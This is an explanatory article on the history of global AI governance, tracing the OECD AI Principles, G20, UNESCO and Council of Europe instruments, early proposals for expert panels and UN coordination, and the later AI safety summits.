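# From the OECD AI Principles to the AI Safety Summits: What Became of Early Hopes for Global AI Governance

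## International bodies, voluntary agreements and the main dates

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements, institutions and working habits through which governments try to steer a technology that crosses their borders. A first wave came between 2018 and 2021. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a set of AI principles in 2019, a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020, and several parts of the United Nations began their own work. None of this was legally binding on any state, though many of the people involved expected it to become stronger.

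A second wave began in November 2023, when the British government brought ministers and AI companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Many of the same governments took part in both waves, but they met in different settings and had different concerns. It is hard to establish how much the early work helped bring about the summits, even though it came first.

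### The bodies and their powers

With few exceptions, international law binds a state only to what that state has accepted. It therefore matters that the bodies below differ in which states belong to them and in whether they can produce anything binding.

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The European Union also takes part in its work. China and India are not members. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists them, along with Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, as "Key Partners", which can join policy discussions but have no seat on the Council, the committee of ambassadors that runs the organisation. The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding. The AI principles are a Recommendation. Any government that formally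 accepts them, whether or not it is an OECD member, is called an "Adherent". Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, counted six non-member Adherents a month after adoption: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD.

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to make law. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements, which are political promises. The presidency rotates every year and the country holding it largely sets the agenda, so one interested government can get the other six to discuss a subject. Japan did this for AI in 2016 and again in 2023.

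The G20 adds China, Russia, India, Brazil and other large economies to the G7's members, and since 2023 has also included the African Union. It has no more legal power than the G7. In June 2019 its leaders, meeting in Osaka, welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD text. As Daly and colleagues pointed out, China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the Osaka meeting extended the OECD's wording to two major powers that had no seat on the Council that adopted it.

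Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's decisions on the UN's budget and internal organisation bind members, but its resolutions on how states should behave, including on AI, are recommendations. It was therefore able to create a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it cannot make governments act on the panel's findings.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, can adopt conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which are not binding. Members must still submit each recommendation to their competent national authorities and report back on what they did. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The United States, which was not a member at the time, rejoined in July 2023 but still had not adopted the text by March 2024, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex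 to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, and its members include the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. It works mainly through treaties, which states outside Europe can help draft and can join. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

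Unlike any of these, the European Union can pass laws that apply directly in its 27 member states and back them with fines, as it did with the AI Act.

### Soft law and treaty law

Soft law means rules or principles that states and companies agree to follow but cannot be legally forced to follow. The standard example in AI governance is the OECD AI Principles, a set of five principles and five recommendations to governments. They were issued as an OECD Recommendation, which the OECD describes as a political commitment with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to carry it out. A government that ignores the principles cannot be taken to court or penalized, but it may face some embarrassment, since an OECD committee reports periodically on how Adherents are implementing them.

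Soft law is quick to make and easy to change. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a committee agreed in May 2018 to set up an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the text in May 2019. When generative AI made the definition of an "AI system" look dated, the Council rewrote it in November 2023 and revised the rest of the text six months later.

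A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. States usually sign a treaty first to signal that they intend to join, then take on the obligation by ratifying it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The example for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes two years of drafting by the 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

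Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention has been slow. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, so the convention was not in force.

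The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but it does not cover national defence or national security activities. CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI* notes that national security activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures".

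Soft law can become binding in two ways. A parliament can copy the agreed wording into domestic legislation, which national courts and regulators then enforce. Australia did this with its Privacy Act of 1988, whose preamble cites a 1980 OECD recommendation on privacy. States can also negotiate a later treaty that builds on the voluntary text. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a non-binding resolution in 1948. In 1966 it adopted two covenants that turned most of the declaration's content into treaty obligations, and these took effect in 1976. Much soft law never becomes binding. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicted that some AI norms would eventually become binding law while others stayed voluntary, and that for many AI issues a treaty would be impossible in the short and medium term.

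### A regime complex

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the search for a single institution had faded within a year, and a "regime complex" would probably emerge instead. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements on one subject, with none in charge of the others.

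Climate policy already works this way. It has a UN framework treaty, a separate protocol on the ozone layer, a scientific assessment body (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC), a dedicated fund, the International Energy Agency and smaller groups of states, cities and banks. No one designed these as a single system, and none has authority over another.

The arrangement has some advantages for AI. Governments can choose who takes part, using the UN when everyone needs a voice and a small group when speed or shared values matter more, and they can start without waiting for a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work and the absence of any body to hold governments to account. A state that dislikes one forum can also turn to another or found a rival, a practice known as forum shopping. The Carnegie paper considered this especially likely between the United States and China,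 and therefore supported the British decision to invite China to Bletchley.

### What governments were worried about

AI became a subject for international ministerial talks in April 2016, when the G7's information and communication technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan. It was their first meeting in about 20 years, according to *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the host, communications minister Sanae Takaichi, presented eight principles for AI development, including human control over AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy, and that the other ministers generally supported further discussion.

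Little of this reached the final text. The joint declaration of the G7 (2016) mentions AI in one passage, listing it with big data, 5G and robotics as a technology whose research the ministers wished to encourage. They added that their policies would take account of its "broader societal and economic implications" while staying neutral between technologies.

The OECD held a forum on AI the same year and a conference in 2017. By 2019 the main concerns were well established. The preamble to the OECD Recommendation lists economic shifts, inequality, competition, changes in the labour market, democracy and human rights, privacy and digital security. Daly and colleagues, surveying the ethics debate that summer, gave algorithmic discrimination, facial recognition, self-driving cars, political manipulation and autonomous weapons as typical topics. They limited their survey to "narrow" AI, meaning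 systems built for one particular task, because most existing applications were of that kind.

The OECD governments also had an economic motive. They believed that people and firms would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that adoption would bring growth. They wrote of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". They also included safety in the text, as a quality that any AI system should have.

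The 2023 agenda was narrower. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, official attention moved to general-purpose models, which could perform a wide range of tasks. The British hosts of the Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable of these models at any given time, and on the severe harm that could come from help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or from systems that people could no longer control. This agenda concerned a handful of companies, whereas the 2019 principles addressed everyone who builds or runs an AI system. It also raised questions that the principles had left open, such as who should test a model before its release and what level of risk is too high.

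Earlier and later concerns about AI differed in emphasis, but they overlapped. Fear of losing control of AI was already part of the Japanese government's case in 2016. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) mentioned predictions that AI would surpass the human brain by 2045 and calls for safeguards against programs running out of control, alongside leaks of personal data. The older worries also persisted. The Carnegie Endowment's March 2024 catalogue of risks included bias, surveillance and unemployment as well as nuclear weapons and superintelligence. According to the same paper, such lists came mostly from the Global North, and policymakers in poorer countries talked more about what AI could do for development.

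### Timeline

Two of the Geneva meetings in the table are easy to confuse. The Global Dialogue of July 2026 was a UN event that drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summit of June 2027 belongs to the series that began at Bletchley and is its fifth, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host the next one in 2028, as Digital Watch reported in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

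| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April 2016 | G7 technology ministers meet in Takamatsu; Japan proposes eight AI principles |
| May 2018 | An OECD committee agrees to form an expert group on AI principles |
| 6 December 2018 | Canada and France announce plans for an International Panel on AI (IPAI) |
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the AI Principles |
| 28–29 June 2019 | G20 leaders in Osaka welcome the G20 AI Principles |
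| 15 June 2020 | Governments launch GPAI |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO members adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| 26 October 2023 | The UN Secretary-General launches a High-Level Advisory Body on AI |
| 30 October 2023 | The G7 publishes the Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom |
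| 3 May 2024 | The OECD Council revises the AI Principles |
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts its AI convention |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, South Korea |
| 3 July 2024 | GPAI and the OECD announce an integrated partnership |
| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe convention opens for signature |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| 26 August 2025 | The UN General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance |
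| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 15 May 2026 | The European Union ratifies the Council of Europe convention |
| 6 July 2026 | The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit (planned) |

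## What people hoped for between 2018 and 2021, and how it was meant to work

Supporters of the early international bodies expected voluntary steps to lead to stronger ones, and several of them wrote down how. This kind of account is called a theory of impact, meaning the sequence of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to a good outcome.

Some expected governments to agree on principles and write them into national policy, which would make their laws compatible. Others wanted an international panel of experts to establish the facts about AI, so that governments that accepted them could negotiate treaties. In the most ambitious plans, the United Nations would coordinate everyone else's work and fill the gaps. Many people held more than one of these hopes, and others were doubtful from the start.

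### From shared principles to compatible laws

When 42 governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, predicted that they would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". The OECD (2019) pointed to its record in other fields, where its privacy guidelines underlay many laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and regulators and investors around the world used its corporate governance principles as a benchmark. OECD staff planned to follow the AI principles with practical guidance for governments.

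Officials in each country would start from the agreed wording when drafting a national strategy or a bill, so their laws would resemble each other and a company could satisfy several governments at once. The privacy precedent only partly supports this. Many countries drew on the OECD privacy guidelines, but their laws could still differ widely. By 2019 the European Union had a single strict data protection law, while the United States had no general federal one.

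The American government also hoped for convergence, and wanted it to favor innovation. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, written for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, Alexander (2019) called the agreement the "first significant step in a global approach" and described it as a set of guidelines for national policies. She explained that the OECD's members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation, so the United States could use the organization to promote a "pro-innovation agenda".

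In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Erdélyi and the computer scientist Goldsmith (2018) made the fullest argument for starting international AI governance early. They reasoned that national AI rules would affect people abroad, conflict with one another, and be politically difficult for governments to undo. They therefore proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would bring together governments, companies and academics, and start work before national policies had diverged.

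Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought that AI would probably need a strong regulator in the end, because violations would be hard to detect and states would be tempted to cheat as AI shifted the balance of power between them. But they considered agreement on such a body "off the table" for the time being, because states would not hand over authority in a field that touched national security, especially when nobody could foresee how the technology would develop. They therefore proposed that the organisation begin informally, with recommendations, guidelines and standards, and said it might become more formal later. They cited the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which gradually turned into the World Trade Organization (WTO), as a precedent. They added that some bodies do well while staying informal, such as the Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors coordinate their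 rules.

They also described how the process goes wrong. Governments may disagree about what the problem is. Groups that lost the argument internationally, or had no seat at the talks, may block the result at home. Negotiators often settle for vague wording that each country then interprets in its own way, which brings back the differences the agreement was supposed to remove.

Broad wording had made the OECD principles easy to accept, but it also exposed them to that last problem. Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019), in *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, complained that almost all AI principles contained only positive aspirations. They doubted that principles without clear red lines changed anyone's behaviour, and noted that some critics dismissed such principles as "ethics washing". They wanted standards specific enough for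 someone to certify compliance.

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Peter Cihon examined the option of using technical standards. Standards had already spread good practice in cybersecurity, environmental management and quality control, with help from treaties, national mandates and government purchasing rules. But he found that market forces were too weak to make companies adopt standards for fundamental research, which is far from any sale and is where new AI capabilities first appear.

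### From an expert panel to treaties

Two weeks after Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI (IPAI), Miailhe (2018), a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued in *AI & Global Governance* that the world needed one. The argument began with competition. Countries differ in how much risk they accept. In a 2017 survey, people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were roughly twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let an AI robot perform major surgery on them. Companies and states were also racing for markets in which the winner might take everything. A country that insisted on safety and privacy could fall behind in the short term, so each had a reason to lower its standards.

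Miailhe proposed a panel for AI modelled on the IPCC, the climate science panel, which he credited with laying the foundation for the policies that "ultimately culminated in the Paris Agreement" of 2015. He argued that AI, like climate change, was complex and uncertain, so a similar panel could build up agreed facts and benchmarks that governments could use to find common ground despite their rivalry. He expected the eventual rules to combine non-binding instruments, such as codes of conduct, with binding legislation, and he thought the EU's data protection law might become a worldwide model.

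Kohler and colleagues pointed to the IPCC, whose first assessment report served as the basis for the UN climate convention. The Paris Agreement later grew out of that convention. They proposed a similar body for AI inside the United Nations, open to every country, with three working groups. One would monitor and forecast what AI systems could do, another would study their effects on society, and the third would review which policies worked. Governments would nominate the scientists. Companies and campaign groups could observe and submit material but could not vote on the final reports.

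Their design differed from the IPCC where they thought the IPCC had failed. They believed that working by consensus had led it to neglect weak signals of catastrophe and questions on which scientists disagreed, so they preferred a qualified majority, with the disagreements set out in the report. IPCC assessments take five to seven years, which they considered too slow for AI, so they asked for a shorter cycle, special reports on unexpected developments and a group to look for early warning signs of transformative AI. They thought a small number of decisive countries might agree on an eventual treaty faster, but that excluded states might evade the rules.

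Supporters of the climate analogy admitted several of its weaknesses. Miailhe acknowledged complaints that the IPCC expressed its uncertainty imprecisely and paid too little attention to political and cultural differences. Kohler and colleagues observed that nearly everyone wants little or no global warming, but people disagree about what kind of AI future they want. AI also has much larger potential benefits than a warmer planet does, and it has direct military uses.

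The climate precedent was also slow. The Paris Agreement came 25 years after the first IPCC report, and it was rather soft, with countries making pledges and reviewing each other's progress under few legal obligations. As Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) pointed out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, negotiators weakened the text so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. An AI panel could therefore repeat the IPCC's success and still not lead to strict rules.

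Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted governments to speed up the adoption of AI, rejected the plan altogether. In *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI" Will Only Set Back Global Cooperation*, published in December 2018, she argued that climate science deals with an objective truth, whereas the disputed questions about AI were about ethics or how much economic disruption a country would accept in return for progress. She said no panel of experts could settle those questions. She also thought a panel would duplicate work already under way in the EU and the UN, and that governments would cooperate better by funding joint research, as Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the French institute DATAIA had begun to do.

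Chivot's objection is strong against a panel that tries to rule on ethics, but weaker against one that reports what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, since researchers can measure much of that. Kohler and colleagues had separated these two tasks, and left the question of which long-term future is desirable to a broader public dialogue.

Later critics raised a more practical difficulty. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review of 49 proposals for new bodies, cites an argument that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, while AI had nothing comparable. According to the review, climate scientists also have plenty of data, but researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get theirs from the companies that hold it. A panel on AI might therefore struggle to produce agreed facts.

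### A United Nations regime to coordinate the rest

In February 2019 seven researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI sent advice to the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The Secretary-General had set up the panel in July 2018, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as chairs, to suggest how governments, companies and others could work together on digital problems. In *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues asked for a "dedicated, legitimate and well-resourced regime" for AI under the UN.

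They divided the dangers by date. Some already existed or would arrive within five years, including biased algorithms, cyberattacks, surveillance, computer-generated propaganda and military systems without proper human oversight. The more distant dangers were mass unemployment, an upset military balance and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning an AI system that performs as well as an average person on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. If the values of such a system did not match society's, it could do catastrophic damage. They wanted one regime for both groups of dangers because early decisions would narrow the later options.

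The regime was to have four objectives:

- **Coordination:** support and connect the work on AI under existing treaties and organisations.
- **Comprehensive coverage:** fill gaps in international rules, for instance on surveillance, cyberwarfare and automated decisions.
- **Cooperation over competition:** encourage AI groups in different countries to work together on projects for the public good.
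- **Collective benefit:** make sure that AI develops responsibly and that people share the gains fairly.

To meet these objectives, Kemp and colleagues suggested three bodies. The first would coordinate international AI law. Rules that affect AI were already developing in shipping, road traffic, cybercrime and data protection, under organisations with different members and functions. The coordinator would help these rules fit together and press for treaties on neglected subjects. Kemp and colleagues cited the UN Environment Programme as a precedent, because it had aligned environmental agreements and helped bring about the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. They also considered an umbrella organisation like the WTO.

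A proposed intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast AI progress. It would track AI's performance on cognitive and economic tasks, record how institutions used algorithms to make decisions, and study possible effects on employment. It would publish full assessments every three years and quicker reports on urgent matters. The proposal welcomed the Canadian and French plan for a panel, but called for that panel to become truly intergovernmental if it succeeded and to cover weapons, which the plan left out.

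The last proposal was a government-funded UN AI Research Organisation. It would build AI for public purposes such as the UN's development goals, and could also do basic research on AI techniques under the safest possible conditions. It was also meant to draw talented people into cooperative work.

The panel's forecasts would inform the rules, and the coordinator would start negotiations where it found gaps. Principles would come up for review every three years. Kemp and colleagues based their voting proposal on the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote alongside governments. They left the legal form open, although a specialised agency such as the World Health Organization has far more independence than a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. They also did not explain why the United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, would pay for such a regime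 or submit to it.

The Cambridge centre had modest expectations of its advice. When a reader asked online whether there was any evidence that advice of this kind mattered, the centre's executive director called open calls for evidence "noisy processes", poorly suited to controversial or very concrete proposals. UN panels received hundreds of submissions. The centre's submissions tended to summarise published work, make uncontroversial recommendations and occasionally keep alive the idea that the safety of very advanced AI deserved attention.

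The executive director thought the main benefit was reputation. Officials could more easily justify spending time with a research centre whose work had featured in a public process, and the serious discussions could then happen in private. Even this benefit was hard to establish, because the universities' names might have secured the same access to officials. By this account, Kemp and colleagues could benefit even if the UN created none of the three bodies.

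The Internet Governance Project, which follows internet policy, doubted that UN high-level panels in general achieved much, and thought the famous names on them only made them look effective. According to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the panel reported in June 2019, and the Secretary-General based a "roadmap" on its report a year later.

Wallach and Marchant (2018) proposed a lighter form of coordination in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*. Their "governance coordinating committee", which they compared to the conductor of an orchestra, would collect information on every AI governance initiative, point out gaps and overlaps, and bring the parties together. It would have no authority over them, because organisations would avoid a body that might take over their work.

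Wallach and Marchant described several ways to enforce voluntary rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission already treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as a deceptive practice. Courts could use an industry standard to judge whether a company had been careful enough. Insurers could demand compliance as a condition of cover, governments could refuse to buy from companies that fell short, and journals and research funders could set similar conditions. None of this required a treaty, but someone had to write rules precise enough to tell when a company had broken them.

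### One central body or many

A year after the UN submission, Cihon and two colleagues who had also worked on it asked whether a central institution was a good idea at all. They looked at the history of trade, environmental and other agreements, and published a journal version of the work, *Fragmentation and the Future*, in December 2020.

They found good reasons for a central body. The WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy had no central body, and its treaties sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. When institutions are scattered, poorer states and campaign groups also cannot afford to send people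 to every meeting.

The main argument against a single institution was that it would be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states had most of the technology and private companies knew more about it than governments did. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and its public failure could discredit better proposals later. Strict rules keep powerful states out, but rules loose enough to attract them may achieve little.

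Some of the evidence was mixed. Campaigners who gave up on one UN forum went elsewhere and won a treaty banning landmines. Rich countries likewise moved talks on intellectual property out of a UN body that favoured developing states. Separate organisations can also converge without anyone directing them, as many trade agreements did over the decades before the WTO.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body mattered more than centralisation itself, and that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For the time being, they advised monitoring whether existing bodies' rules and principles contradicted each other, whether the bodies were taking steps to complement each other's work, and whether they filled gaps by themselves, for example on AI-enabled cyberwarfare or high-level machine intelligence. They suggested that the OECD's new AI observatory or a UN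 coordination board could review these questions regularly.

In a May 2020 revision of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) also changed their position and no longer thought that a new organisation was necessarily the best choice. They had made their original proposal when governments were hardly discussing the matter, and several bodies had since begun work. They considered four of these as possible leaders: the OECD observatory, UNESCO, GPAI (the successor to IPAI) and a roundtable in Dubai. The OECD had the best record of setting standards but did not represent the whole world. GPAI was still too undefined to judge. They still wanted one lead organisation, and warned that people were losing enthusiasm because so many groups had produced so little that governments could use.

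The Carnegie Endowment noted that by December 2023 even the UN's advisory body on AI assumed there would be several institutions.

### Doubts about planning years ahead

Several people who wrote the UN submission worked at the Oxford centre that Allan Dafoe led. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) predicted that any attempt to write a plan for the international control of AI many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail".

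Dafoe's example was the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined such weapons in 1913, and his writing helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to do so in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow over Eastern Europe, espionage, technical details of bomb production and the character of a few individuals, none of which anyone could have planned for. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that the most useful preparation was to have experts with broad knowledge who could adapt and had the trust of those in power.

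He therefore judged research by what it gave to the people who would later make the important decisions. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from the competence, contacts and credibility that researchers gained and the younger people they trained, rather than from the written product. He still thought drafting plans was worthwhile, because it taught people about the problem.

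By this standard, the 2019 submission could succeed even if no official ever acted on it. Dafoe's theory is therefore hard to test, since almost any research project trains somebody. A fair test has to establish whether these experts were advising governments when the decisions were made, and whether their advice changed those decisions.

Some people had a more basic doubt about whether a treaty or a UN agency would help, even if governments could agree on one. By 2021, there was little agreement among those who funded and carried out research on the long-term risks of AI about which intermediate goals would do more good than harm, or even about whether slower progress in AI would make the world safer. A few aims seemed clearly worthwhile, such as technical research on making AI systems do what their designers want, and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a system is safe.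 Beyond these, much of the effort went into scholarships, career advice and training.

### How to tell whether the hopes came true

Each of these hopes depends on several steps, and the early ones are the easiest to achieve and to count. Governments can sign principles and then ignore them, and a panel can publish reports that no negotiator reads. The criteria below therefore concern the later steps. It also matters whether the same thing would have happened anyway.

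| Hope | How it was meant to work | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles lead to compatible laws | Governments agree on broad principles. Officials use them to write national strategies and laws, which come to resemble each other. | Binding national rules take their content from the principles, and companies can comply in several countries without meeting conflicting demands. A strategy that merely cites the principles is a partial success. |
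| An expert panel leads to treaties | Scientists from many countries assess the evidence on AI. Governments accept the findings and negotiate on that basis. | Rival governments, including the United States and China, accept the same assessment, and negotiators use it to reach an agreement with real obligations. |
| A UN regime coordinates the rest | A central body connects existing rules, finds the gaps and starts negotiations to fill them. | International bodies stop contradicting each other, divide up the work and produce rules on neglected subjects. If they manage this without a central body, the aim is met but the proposed method was unnecessary. |
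| Expertise is ready when governments need it | Research trains people and gives them knowledge, contacts and credibility before the important decisions arrive. | People from this field advise governments at the decisive moments, and their advice changes what governments do. |

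## How the OECD AI Principles spread into national strategies and law

The OECD AI Principles were the main test of the hope that shared principles would lead to compatible laws. Experts drafted them, 42 governments adopted them, the G20 took them to countries outside the OECD, and OECD staff began recording what each government did next. European law now uses their definition of an "AI system" almost word for word. But the duties that governments attach to the definition still differ widely, and it is much harder to show that the principles changed governments' goals.

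### The expert group and the ten points

Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister for science and ICT, chaired the expert group that prepared the principles in 2018 and 2019. The OECD list of participants includes officials, trade unionists and a privacy campaigner, along with staff from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which supplied two of the members, twenty governments had representatives. Olivia Erdélyi, who had proposed an international AI organisation, was part of the New Zealand delegation. Nicolas Miailhe, who wanted an AI panel like the one on climate change, was an invited expert, and Fiona Alexander came from the US Commerce Department. Russia, which is not an OECD member, had two people in the group, while China had none.

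One subgroup worked on defining AI, and another on the stages of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. Their work informed the definitions in the Recommendation, and the OECD later published it as a policy paper. A committee of government delegates approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

The Recommendation has two parts. The first contains five principles for everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI. In the current wording, published by the OECD, they cover:

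1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
2. Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: organisations should build in safeguards such as human oversight.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
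4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that misbehaves.
5. Accountability: organisations should answer for their systems, keep records of data and decisions, and manage risks at every stage.

The second part contains five recommendations to governments:

1. Invest in AI research, including open datasets and open-source tools.
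2. Give a wide range of people access to data, computing power and networks.
3. Let developers test systems in controlled settings, review existing regulations, and work with other countries so that their rules fit together.
4. Train people to use AI and support workers who lose their jobs to it.
5. Cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and on ways to measure AI development.

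The Recommendation contains no list of forbidden uses and no numerical limits, and nobody has the job of deciding whether a particular system complies.

### The G20 version

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019. The group's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD vote, and attached a set of AI principles to their statement. These repeated the five OECD principles almost word for word, including the call to respect human rights and democratic values.

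The ministers changed the status of the text. They wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, a diplomatic phrase that commits nobody to anything. They also left out the OECD's definitions and its instructions to report on progress. This made it easier for China and Russia to accept a reference to democratic values, because no one would examine their record on them. China, Russia and India have not become Adherents.

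### Adherents and monitoring

The number of Adherents rose from 42 in May 2019 to 46 by July 2021, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case. It has barely changed since. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that in April 2024 the European Commission told EU member states it intended to declare the Union's adherence. In May 2024 the OECD (2024) announced a total of 47. The OECD overview page still gives that figure, but Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported Saudi Arabia's accession in June 2025, so the true figure is probably 48.

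The OECD opened an online AI Policy Observatory in February 2020 to track what these governments do. Twice a year it invites a contact person in each participating country to report new policies through a survey with fields for budget, type of measure and intended beneficiaries. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions by January 2024, including 850 supplied by Adherents and the EU. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 Adherents had one by the time of the report.

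OECD staff took the number of initiatives as a sign of commitment to the principles. This is weak evidence, because governments were reporting on themselves and some of the measures are older than the principles. The report's transparency examples include a 2016 French law on government algorithms and the EU's data protection regulation, adopted the same year. The report also lists Japan's AI research guidelines as in line with the principles. Those guidelines date from 2017 and grew out of proposals Japan had taken to the G7 a year earlier, so in this case Japan probably influenced the OECD.

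The same OECD report contains some better evidence of the principles' influence. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies drew on the principles, and OECD staff saw them reflected in the cross-sector principles of Israel and the United Kingdom. But the measures on human rights were mostly non-binding guidelines, and few governments had any system for evaluating whether their strategies worked.

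The OECD has since added an index that assesses countries' progress. In 2026 it presented a toolkit to help governments design AI policy, produced with GPAI, with which it had merged its AI work (OECD, 2026). The next formal report to the Council is due by May 2029, after which ten years may pass between reports.

### The 2024 revision

By 2024 people were using AI to produce convincing fake pictures and text, which the principles barely addressed. On 3 May the OECD revised them, adding misinformation to the human rights principle and telling developers to guard against deliberate misuse as well as accidents. It also added threats to intellectual property and labour rights to the risks that organisations should manage. It moved record-keeping and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle because it considered them relevant to all five principles.

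The most important addition for safety was the passage on overriding, repairing or retiring a system that behaves badly. The summits influenced this addition. The OECD report proposed it in response to discussions about humans losing control of AI, and cited the Bletchley summit of November 2023 as one place where governments had discussed this.

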